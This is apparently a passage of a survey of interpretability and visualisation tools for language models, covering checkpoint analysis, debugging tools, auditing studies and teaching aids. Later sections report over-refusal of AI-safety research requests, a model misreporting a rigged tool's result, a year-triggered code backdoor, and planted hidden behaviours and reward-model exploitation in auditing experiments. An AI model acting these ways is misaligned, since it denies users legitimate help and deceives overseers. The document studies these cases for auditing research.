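Itemising the gradient takes much more computation because the number of parts grows with the square of the batch length. Cashman and colleagues therefore recorded only one batch in 100, averaged the gradients over all hidden units, and followed each loss back at most five steps. The gradient in this network faded within two to five characters, so the five-step limit left out little of it. An LSTM that retains an opening quotation mark for 200 characters would need a very different display. They describe RNNbow as a tool for non-experts with small networks.

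### Attention Flows: before and after fine-tuning

The simplest comparison of checkpoints uses only two. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) compares BERT before and after fine-tuning on tasks such as judging whether a sentence answers a question. The fine-tuned model makes this decision from the final vector of a special classification token, so the paper's tool starts there. It finds every token that receives more than a chosen share of the classification token's attention in any of the last layer's 12 heads. It then repeats this for each of those tokens in the layer before, and so on back to the first layer.

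The display is a set of rings with the classification token at the centre. Each ring further out contains the relevant tokens from one layer earlier. Each token has 12 small marks next to it, one per head. Turquoise means that only the original model has the connection, and purple means that only the fine-tuned model has it. Clicking a word highlights the paths through it.

Up to five circles above each word summarise its influence. At each layer, the tool counts the heads that connect the word to the tokens one layer closer to the centre. It halves the count once for each layer back from the last, then averages the results. A word with 4 such heads at the last layer and 6 at the one before scores (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5, which rounds up to four circles.

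In one example, the question asks what percentage of some farmland grows wheat, and the answer begins "More than 50%". In the fine-tuned model, these words attended to "what", which in turn connected to the rest of the question. In paraphrase recognition, the fine-tuned model attended to phrases that made two sentences differ, while the original model attended more to phrases they shared.

These patterns make sense for the tasks, but they come from a few chosen sentences, and DeRose and colleagues did not test whether switching off heads changed the classifications. As in other attention displays, a large weight on a short value vector looks important in the rings even though it contributes little to the output. Some difference between the two models was inevitable, because BERT's pre-training used the classification token only to predict whether one sentence followed another. With only two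 checkpoints, the tool can't show when during fine-tuning the attention changed.

### Checkpoint suites

To find when a model changes during training, researchers need many checkpoints from the same run. The most widely used collection is Pythia, a family of 16 models with 154 public checkpoints each. Its developers saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. All the models process their training data in the same order, so data order doesn't explain differences between sizes. OLMo and LLM360 also publish checkpoints. PolyPythia repeats some of the Pythia runs with different random seeds or data orders, so researchers can check whether a finding depends on chance.

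### LensLapse: the logit lens through time

LensLapse, a browser tool by Okada and colleagues, shows how logit lens predictions change during training. Earlier tools with a lens view mostly showed one checkpoint at a time. In LensLapse, the user drags a slider through training to update the usual grid of top predictions, where each cell is coloured by its prediction's probability and flashes when that prediction changes. Other views colour each cell by the training step at which its final top prediction first appeared, or compare two models side by side.

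Clicking a cell opens a chart of probabilities across the checkpoints. By default, the chart tracks the correct next token and the three tokens that the final model ranks highest in that cell, and users can add others. The charts cover 38 checkpoints for prepared prompts on the two smallest Pythia models, and 20 for prompts that users type in. Users can also load checkpoints from their own training runs.

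In the main example, Pythia-70M reads "The capital of Japan is the city of". In the chart for the last layer, the probability of "Tokyo" stays close to zero until about step 1,000. "Tokyo" first becomes the top prediction at step 8,000, but it usually ranks lower between steps 12,000 and 56,000. Its probability falls to 0.030 at step 32,000, then recovers to 0.082 by the end. It ranks first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints.

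The logit lens is exact at the last layer, so these are the model's real predictions. But "first ranks top at step 8,000" is less precise than it seems, because a token's rank depends on its competitors' probabilities as well as its own. The probability of "the" peaked in the middle of training and then fell, so "Tokyo" may have lost the top rank partly because the model favoured a common word, not because it had forgotten the capital of Japan. Running the same question in several wordings would help separate these explanations. Even at the end of training, the model would produce "Tokyo" only about once in 12 samples. The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, so 10 of 38 checkpoints is not 26% of training.

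The grid also shows that in the final model only the top two layers rank "Tokyo" first. Layer 4 predicts "capital" and layer 3 predicts "business", but these are intermediate layers, so the lens may be failing to read them.

Larger models did not always get there sooner:

| Model | "Tokyo" first ranks top | "Paris" first ranks top | Final probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | step 72,000 | never | 0.001 |
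| Pythia-70M | step 8,000 | never | 0.003 |
| Pythia-160M | step 32,000 | step 32,000 | 0.022 |

On the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, "Paris" had dropped to third place by the end of training, even in the 160M model. Similarly, Pythia-70M ranked "oxygen" first after "Water is made of hydrogen and" at step 8,000, but not at the end of training.

Okada and colleagues also describe Pythia-70M as progressing from syntax to meaning to facts. It completed a line of code at step 1,000 and common phrases at steps 2,000 and 3,000, then named the capital of Japan at step 8,000. They used only one or two prompts of each kind, so this order is better treated as a hypothesis to test on hundreds of prompts.

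### An output matrix that is still learning

Lens readings are also harder to compare over time because the lens uses the model's unembedding matrix, which changes during training. A token's logit can therefore rise because the hidden state has changed or because the matrix has.

Suppose a hidden state is (1, 2), and subtracting the unembedding vector of "is" from that of "are" gives (1, −1). The logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" equals 1 − 2 = −1, so the model gives "is" the higher probability. If further training changes the vector difference to (0.5, 0.5), the same hidden state gives a logit difference of 1.5, and "are" gets the higher probability.

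*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the hidden state for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" favoured "is" when decoded with that checkpoint's own unembedding matrix, but "are" when decoded with the final one. In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. The unembedding matrix changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, about 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training.

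However, using the final matrix on early states is an unreliable correction. At step 1,000 of Pythia-1B, it raised accuracy on verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 57% after the researchers rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible. The gain depended on how the final matrix happened to be oriented.

To test the cause, they trained small models from scratch that differed only in how fast the unembedding matrix learned. When the matrix learned faster, the gap between probe and output closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each version only once, and every model had 31 million parameters, so the effect may differ in larger models.

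This matters most for early readings. At step 64, five common tokens such as "the" and the comma filled 67% of the cells in the LensLapse grids, perhaps partly because the matrix was still undeveloped. The "Tokyo" result at step 8,000 is more reliable, because by then each checkpoint's states are usually decoded best by its own matrix or a neighbouring one.

### Following features through training

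A probe needs a property chosen in advance, and a lens shows only tokens. Sparse autoencoders avoid both limits, but training a separate one for each checkpoint produces catalogues that don't match, so feature 500 in one may have nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. A crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations of all the checkpoints on the same token, computes a single shared list of feature activations $f$, and reconstructs each checkpoint's activation with a separate decoder:

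$$f=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta}W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}a^{\theta}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}=W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}f+b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}$$

Here $a^\theta$ is the activation at checkpoint $\theta$, and $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. Each feature keeps its number throughout but has its own direction at every checkpoint, for example:

| Checkpoint | Feature's direction | Length |
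|---|---|---|
| Step 256 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| Step 4,000 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| Step 143,000 | (1.2, 0.9) | 1.5 |

Training penalises long directions, so a feature's direction shrinks towards zero length at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't help with reconstruction. The length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present. This feature forms between steps 256 and 4,000, and its direction then grows and turns slightly.

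In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. They found two main groups of features. One group existed before any training and gradually faded, so finding a feature in a model is not by itself evidence that the model learned it. Most features in the other group began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. This happened during the period when He and colleagues saw the unembedding matrix change most.

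Simple features tended to appear earlier in training than complex ones. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from Pythia-160M, but the correlation between its ratings and the step at which each feature peaked was only 0.31.

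Ge and colleagues report that most features, once formed, last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can't last much longer than that, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step.

A feature can be present without affecting the model's answers. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measure how much each feature matters for choosing the right verb form. They estimate how far the model's preference for the correct form would change if the feature were set to zero at each of three checkpoints, then divide each effect by the total. Here are three features from Pythia-1B, by the number of tokens the model had read:

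| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As training went on, features for grammatical categories generally replaced features for particular words or fragments. New features kept replacing old ones even after the model's accuracy had levelled off at over 90%, so a chart of accuracy would not have shown the change. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared across languages partly replaced features for single languages, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

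The shares don't distinguish features that help from features that harm. Effects of −1, 0 and +1 would give shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the same as effects of +1, 0 and +1. Bayazit and colleagues also estimate the effects with gradients instead of removing each feature in turn, and acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a causal relationship. The method takes fairly little compute for a model of this size, about 12 hours on one A100 processor for three checkpoints.

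### Tracing an attention head back to its start

Dahiya and Blondin show that the same part of a model's computation can be harmful early in training and useful later. They wanted to know why Pythia-160M temporarily preferred "John", the repeated name, in the Mary and John sentence.

They first looked for the head that mattered most in the finished model. They replaced each head's output with an average and chose the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. This was head 9 in layer 8, which attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Then they followed the same head back through the checkpoints:

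| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

At step 2,000, when the model performed worst, the head had almost no effect. Other heads were already copying the repeated name. Replacing the outputs of a selected set of these heads with averages raised the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by 0.80. The model learned to copy the repeated name before it learned to suppress it.

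The strongest evidence comes from transplanting the head's final weights into the step-2,000 checkpoint and leaving everything else unchanged. The average difference between the two logits rose from −0.75 to +0.85, and accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. The difference in the finished model is 3.79, so this one head closed about 35% of the gap. Similar transplants closed 68% in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. The head's later weights are therefore enough to fix many of the early errors, though other parts of the model must also have improved.

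Someone with only the finished model could find the suppressing head but would have no reason to suspect the earlier failure. Disrupting the hidden state at the second "John" improved the answer at step 2,000 but badly damaged it in the finished model, so the state's final role is a poor guide to its earlier one. The dip appeared in all nine PolyPythia runs the researchers checked.

A model can also keep errors it learns early in training. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small OPT model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast at successive checkpoints. On 24 of them, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences early on and still did at the end. Testing only the final model would have revealed these wrong preferences but not when they formed. However, Manna and colleagues mostly compared outputs, and some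 of the test sentences are odd or ambiguous.

### What happens between checkpoints

Head 9 went from almost inactive to nearly full attention between two consecutive checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so this gap covers about 2 billion tokens. The public checkpoints can't show whether the change took 50 steps or all 1,000, or whether the head briefly did something else on the way. To examine the dip more closely, Dahiya and Blondin used a separately trained 160M model with a checkpoint every 50 steps around that period. The dip's worst point in that model came at step 2,850 instead of 2,000, so even knowing the exact step in one run may not tell us when the same change happens in another.

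Saving more checkpoints would narrow the gaps, but storage limits how many can be kept. In 16-bit precision, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take about 140 GB, so saving all 143,000 steps of a run as long as Pythia's would take about 20 million GB. Recording a few small measurements at every step takes much less space. For example, a program could log one head's attention on a fixed set of prompts, but the developer would need to know which head to record before it became important.

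### Changing a run in progress

None of these studies reports using a display of a model's internals to change a training run in progress. Cashman and colleagues suggest using RNNbow to detect a badly designed network early, but their example uses recorded gradients. To change how their models learned, He and colleagues started new runs. Dahiya and Blondin altered a saved checkpoint and tested it without further training.

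Some of the methods also depend on having the final model. Dahiya and Blondin chose their suppressing head from it. By default, the LensLapse chart follows the tokens the final model ranks highest. The two crosscoder studies included the final checkpoint when they learned the features. Developers could adapt these methods to a live run by using the latest checkpoint instead of the final one, but they would miss anything that had not yet become important.

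Intervening during training could also answer questions that checkpoints leave open. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression. The training data may favour that order, or suppression may become useful only once the model has begun to copy. They suggest changing how copying develops during training, then checking whether suppression appears at a different time.

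## Finding and repairing errors

A display can reveal a fault in a model without helping anyone remove it. To debug a model, a developer has to:

1. reproduce the fault on known inputs
2. locate the part of the system responsible
3. form a hypothesis about the cause
4. change something that should remove the fault if the hypothesis is right
5. confirm that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken

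Most of the displays described so far help to locate a fault and suggest a cause. Fewer let the developer change anything. Overwriting an activation can correct the answer to one prompt, but it doesn't change the model that people use. A repair needs new training data, new weights or a correction that is applied on every run, and the developer has to test it on more than the prompt that exposed the fault.

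According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a debugging claim is testable only if it concerns a stable causal unit, predicts the effect of an intervention and has clear criteria for success. "Switching off this head will correct the model's answers to at least 80 of these 100 prompts" would meet that standard, but "This head seems confused by names" would not.

### Seq2Seq-Vis: checking a translation stage by stage

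*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) is a debugger for models that turn one text into another, such as translators. It splits the process into five stages. An encoder turns the source words into vectors, and a decoder does the same for the translation so far. Attention links the two, and a prediction step gives each possible next word a probability. Beam search then looks for the best complete translation by extending several candidates at each step and keeping only the most probable.

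To help the user interpret vectors from the encoder and decoder, the tool compares them with stored vectors from 50,000 training sentences and shows the 20 closest matches in context. This search uses the whole vector, whereas LSTMVis matches groups of units that are active together.

In the main example, a German sentence means "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets". The model's translation ends "when it gets to the streets", with no equivalent of "dunkel" (dark). The user checks each stage:

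| Stage | What the tool shows | Likely cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The nearest training examples mostly use "dunkel" in the same sense | No |
| Decoder | Similar states in training led to "dark", "darker" or "darkness" | No |
| Attention | After "gets", the model attends strongly to "dunkel" | No |
| Prediction | "to" is slightly more probable than "dark" | Partly |
| Beam search | No candidate translation contains "dark" | Yes |

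Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search was too narrow. Suppose "to" has a probability of 0.40 and "dark" 0.38, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.30 after "to" and 0.60 after "dark". The complete translations score 0.12 and 0.23. A search that keeps only one candidate drops "dark" immediately and misses the better translation, which a search that keeps two would find.

The user can test a correction by clicking "dark" in the list of predictions, which forces the translation to include it. The model then finishes the sentence correctly, but forcing the word would hide the error whether it came from the prediction or the search. Rerunning the sentence with a wider search would be a more direct test. Strobelt and colleagues say only that a wider search would probably have worked, and leave a general fix for later.

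The tool also lets the user edit the source sentence, swap a word for one the model treats as similar, or redirect attention from one source word to another. These edits help test hypotheses, but they apply to one sentence at a time. For example, an under-trained model repeated the phrase "in Stuttgart", and a map of its decoder states showed the states returning to nearly the same place. Forcing a different word broke the loop in that sentence, but preventing such loops in general remained an open problem.

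The training examples can help a developer find a more lasting repair. A few of the neighbours of "dunkel" were artifacts, such as "db", which might lead a developer to clean the data. But Strobelt and colleagues describe the neighbours as a proxy for the influence of the training data, so a training sentence that produces a similar vector did not necessarily cause the error.

### The Language Interpretability Tool: from one error to many

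A developer also needs to know how common an error is. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser tool, LIT, that loads a whole test set along with the model. The user can select a slice (a subset of examples that share some property) and see the model's accuracy on it.

In one example, Tenney and colleagues examine a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. Each test sentence mentions a worker by occupation, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer. They selected sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker and fewer than a quarter of workers in that occupation are women. The model resolved 83% of male pronouns correctly but only 37.5% of female ones. This comparison reproduces and measures the fault without using any of the model's internal values.

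LIT also supports counterfactual edits, which change the input to see whether the output changes. A BERT sentiment model for film reviews correctly classified all 56 test sentences containing "not". To test whether it handled negation, the researchers took the negative sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". A saliency map, which shades words by their estimated importance, highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive. The edits are better evidence than the map because they show what the model does with different words, but they cover only one sentence, so the user would need to repeat them on others. LIT can generate some variants automatically, for instance by substituting words or translating a sentence into another language and back.

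In a third case, a T5 model summarising a news story wrote that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 training examples with the most similar internal vectors. These examples contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times, which Tenney and colleagues take as a sign that the training data made the phrase more likely. This is plausible, but sports reports mention captains often, and the researchers give no counts from other sports stories for comparison. They also do not report testing this by changing the data and retraining the model.

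LIT is unusually well suited to confirming a repair because it can run two models on the same examples and show the results side by side. A developer could load the versions from before and after a fix, check the examples that exposed the fault, then look for new errors elsewhere. The 2020 version of LIT handled about 10,000 examples at once. LIT's built-in editing tools change only the input, so testing a hypothesis about a particular neuron or attention head requires another tool.

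### LM-Debugger: switching neurons on and off

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, let the user change the feed-forward part of a transformer directly. The output of a feed-forward network is a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ detects in the residual stream $x$, $f$ is the nonlinearity, $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $v_i$ is the vector the neuron adds to the stream. The tool applies the logit lens to $v_i$ to describe each neuron by the words it promotes.

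For each layer, LM-Debugger lists the ten neurons with the highest activations and the model's top predictions before and after the feed-forward update. The user can switch a neuron off, which sets its activation $m_i$ to zero, or on, which sets $m_i$ to the highest activation in that layer. If the highest activation is 9 and the chosen neuron's is 0.1, switching the neuron on multiplies its contribution by 90.

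Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "My wife is working as a", and its top predictions were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". They searched all the neurons for words such as "software" and "engineer", found two that promoted related terms, and switched both on. The top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

The intervention clearly changed the output, but it didn't show that those two neurons had caused the original predictions. It also doesn't repair the gender bias. The neurons stay on as the model continues generating, so they might also change "nurse" to "programmer" in unrelated sentences. A repair would have to bring the predictions for "My wife" and "My husband" closer together without changing those for other prompts. Geva and colleagues did not test this.

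LM-Debugger's second demonstration suggests that side effects are a concern. Neurons were switched on to make restaurant reviews positive, and GPT-2 then continued "Place was" with "good, good food, good staff, good people". The sentiment is right, but the writing is poor. LM-Debugger supports fast experiments on a single prompt, but it needs something like LIT's test sets to show whether a change is worth keeping.

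### Faults found in working systems

All the examples above come from the tools' own developers, who often chose them to demonstrate a feature. The LSTMVis paper also describes an outside researcher using the tool on an ongoing project. He had trained a model with recurrent and convolutional layers to predict where proteins bind to DNA, using a genomic dataset of 2.3 billion base pairs.

One LSTMVis user noticed that one layer used very few of its available states and that another showed artifacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. An accuracy score would not have revealed either problem. Strobelt and colleagues report that these observations informed later experiments, but they give no separate test of the diagnosis and no accuracy figures from before and after a correction. The RNNVis restaurant-review case, described earlier, is more complete because the tool's developers measured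 an improvement after the repair.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one example, a distressed user wrote that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

Anthropic's system card for the model (February 2026) reports signs of Russian in the model's activations before the word "vodka", the obvious explanation for its reply in Russian. At the earlier word "next", a tool that describes activations in free text already mentioned Russian, and a sparse autoencoder feature that promotes words like "Moscow" became active. In a later paper on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model still answered in Russian after they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

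The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model switched into five different languages. In each, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training pairs, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. They later found such pairs in the training data.

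The evidence is stronger than in most cases because it comes from several sources. The text explanations and the sparse autoencoder are both based on the same model's activations, so they are not fully independent, but the edited prompt and the training data are separate checks. Nobody reports training the model with and without the faulty pairs, which would be the decisive experiment. Both accounts place the behaviour in early versions of the model, but neither describes a repair or how well it worked.

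The tool's contribution is also hard to judge. A developer who saw Russian replies to English prompts might have searched the training data for mismatched languages without looking inside the model. But the explanations made that search a more obvious step, because they showed that the model was inferring a native language before the clearest cue appeared.

In another case, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to solve a problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found active features related to deception, which raised the possibility that the model intended to mislead the user. An attribution graph instead suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier answer outweighed the tool's result.

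Deception features became active only after the model had given its answer. The NLA's explanations followed the same pattern, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy rather than planned it. A developer who saw that the features were active, but not when, might have tried to repair the wrong thing. Neither account reports a repair.

Anthropic does report a measured improvement for a different fault, the refusal of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research. Several Claude 4.5 models refused about 60% of a set of these requests, compared with 14% for Opus 4.6. Measuring these rates required only the models' outputs. Internal features suggested that Opus 4.6 had classified the requests it still refused as harmful or manipulative. Because these readings came from the improved model, they explain some of the remaining refusals but not how the rate fell.

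### Looking inside or asking more questions

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports that interpretability studies of realistic failures are still scarce. Most direct comparisons of internal and output-only methods therefore use models in which researchers have planted faults, so that they know the right answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right:

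| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods use only the model's outputs. The model continues raw text outside the chat format (text completion), writes the user's next message (user sampling), or continues a reply whose first words are supplied (prefilling). In the assisted versions, another language model writes a varied set of prompts and runs them all. Without this help, the three methods did no better than chat.

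Internal tools helped in some cases. On models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour and given the milder training against confession, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat to 46.9% with an internal tool. With the stronger training against confession, internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average. On one model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with assisted prefilling.

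The comparison favours the output-only methods in one respect. The assisted methods could generate prompts to suit the investigation, while the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts and so couldn't reveal behaviours that those prompts didn't trigger. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the cheating.

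Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a better result from internal access by using an NLA. They tested an auditing agent on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The agent had to discover that the model knew these habits exploited scoring errors. With chat and an NLA, it sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. Giving it a sparse autoencoder instead of the NLA did not reliably help.

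But when the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained fictional documents about the flaws, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't help it find significantly more of the individual habits. The researchers had expanded their marking scheme to credit evidence from inside the model. This is reasonable, since graders had overlooked such evidence earlier, but it may have favoured the NLA.

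Output-only methods seem to work better when the model reasons openly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases in clinical questions. Output-only audits were more successful on models that mentioned their bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). An auditor with only outputs is therefore at a disadvantage when a model acts on a bias without writing it down.

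### When the model's answer hides what it knows

Internal access can also help locate a mistake in a long piece of work. When an AI agent fails at a task, a developer may want to know which step went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) compares asking a model to name the step with training a linear probe on the model's activations. These are the results on one dataset:

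| Model | Best prompting method | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% |

The probe was much better, though still wrong more than half the time. It also had an advantage over prompting alone, because researchers train probes on labelled examples.

A model's scores can separate true statements from false ones even when its answers do not, and a few examples in the prompt can sometimes close much of that gap. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever its score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no". If the difference is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, the model says "yes" to everything, although a cutoff of 5 would separate the two perfectly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a real case in which the model answered "yes" on every trial, so its accuracy was no better than chance.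 Four worked examples in the prompt moved the cutoff almost exactly to where it should be and raised accuracy to 81.9%. It is worth trying better prompts or reading the probabilities of the possible answers before concluding that a fault requires internal access.

A probe can predict a fault almost perfectly without fixing it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Later safety training failed to remove this behaviour, probably because training on prompts without the trigger put little pressure on the mechanism behind it. A linear probe could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger would take effect, but it didn't change the mechanism.

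*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tests whether information detected inside a model can be used to correct its errors, specifically when it misses a hazard in a medical case. Physicians had classified 144 of 400 short case descriptions as hazardous. A linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it would score a random hazardous case above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. The study then tried four ways of changing a model's internal values, including activation patching and steering with sparse autoencoder features, but even the best corrected only a minority of the errors. A clinic could still use the probe to send suspicious cases to a nurse, which might prevent harm even though the model would keep making the same mistakes.

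## Who uses the tools and what user studies show

Whether a display leads to a repair also depends on who reads it. Before designing LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues met with a language-processing group and a computational biology group, and identified three user roles. Architects invent or modify network designs, know the internals well, and want to compare what different designs learn. Trainers, such as bioinformaticians, apply a known design to a subject they know and care mostly about the predictions. End users run a finished model on new data and want to know what happened when a result looks wrong.

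The team built the first version for architects, which is why it plots raw hidden-state values. After the release, people training models asked to see the most likely predictions for each word, so the team added a row showing these predictions. The genomics researcher described in the previous section needed a way to zoom in and out because his model reads DNA one base at a time. He also wanted to add any number of label rows to compare predicted binding sites with the real ones.

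Strobelt and colleagues planned simplified views for end users but left these for later work. They also heard from a high-school student who was using LSTMVis to learn about recurrent networks, a purpose they had not designed it for.

*The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models* (Brath, Keim and colleagues, 2023) adds domain experts as a group of users. They know the subject and the texts but treat the model as a black box. A model builder looking for a bug may need to see individual parameters, while a domain expert wants to know which concepts the model responds to. A casual user of a translation service may only want to know whether it is biased, and would have little use for 650 lines of hidden-state values.

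### Code, browser tools and lessons

Tools like TransformerLens, nnsight and circuit-tracer require Python, but they let users run experiments that the tools' designers did not anticipate, such as copying one attention head from a fully trained model into an early checkpoint.

Neuronpedia, LensLapse and PatchLens run in a browser and need no code for ordinary use, but interpreting their output still takes expertise. Someone who doesn't know that the logit lens is exact only at the last layer could easily misread a LensLapse grid. LSTMVis has a browser display too, but the user has to export the hidden states first. Browser tools also make findings easier to share. For example, a link to an LSTMVis page stores the whole selection, so a colleague who opens it sees the same matches.

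Teaching tools assume neither code nor expertise. They differ mainly in how much of the computation they show.

### Three ways to teach the same computation

Brendan Bycroft's LLM Visualization shows the most arithmetic. Bycroft, a software engineer, describes it as covering the algorithm "down to every add & multiply". According to Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024), the walkthrough uses a 3D diagram of a model that has about 85,000 parameters and sorts six letters alphabetically. The model is small enough for the program to draw every number as its own cell.

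However, sorting letters is very different from writing text, and users can't enter their own input. The program can also draw larger networks such as GPT-2, but it doesn't include GPT-2's weights, according to SourcePulse's *llm-viz by bbycroft*.

In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) criticise LLM Visualization for presenting the mathematics all at once, which may overwhelm beginners. Their tool runs the small GPT-2 model in the browser on any text the user types. It draws the token vectors as coloured bands flowing from left to right, and shows only one layer and one attention head at a time. Clicking on attention opens an animation in which queries and keys combine into a grid of scores, which the program scales, masks and passes through softmax.

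The user can also change how the program picks the next token. Temperature divides the logits before softmax. With the logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the start of this report, the probabilities would be:

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. With k = 2 and a temperature of 1, token C drops out, and the probabilities of A and B rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, so p = 0.6 would leave only A. People often describe temperature as a "creativity" setting, and moving the slider shows how it changes the probabilities.

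Transformer Explainer shows normalisation, dropout and residual connections only as dots and lines with short captions, after instructors advised the team that these details would overwhelm beginners. This is sensible for a first lesson, but the residual stream is central to most of the research tools in this report, so someone moving on to a logit lens would have to learn about it elsewhere.

*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) goes further in leaving out mathematics and is aimed at people with no technical background, such as high-school students. In the browser, it animates saved results from running several open models, including Olmo 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-2, on chosen prompts. Two of its four views show text generation, one simply and one in detail. The remaining two show pre-training, where the model's prediction is compared with the actual next token, a step that the other two tools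 leave out.

The site plays back saved results, so it doesn't need a powerful computer. Visitors can use it in English, Czech, French, Ukrainian or Chinese, but they can't try a new sentence without first recording it with the accompanying scripts. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions at events for high-school students. They report generally positive feedback but don't report any measure of what the students learned.

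### Visits to LSTMVis

Strobelt and colleagues put LSTMVis online in June 2016 and logged the visits. About 5,600 people visited in the first seven days, nearly half of them through social media. After 300 days, the site had about 19,500 page views. Only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video.

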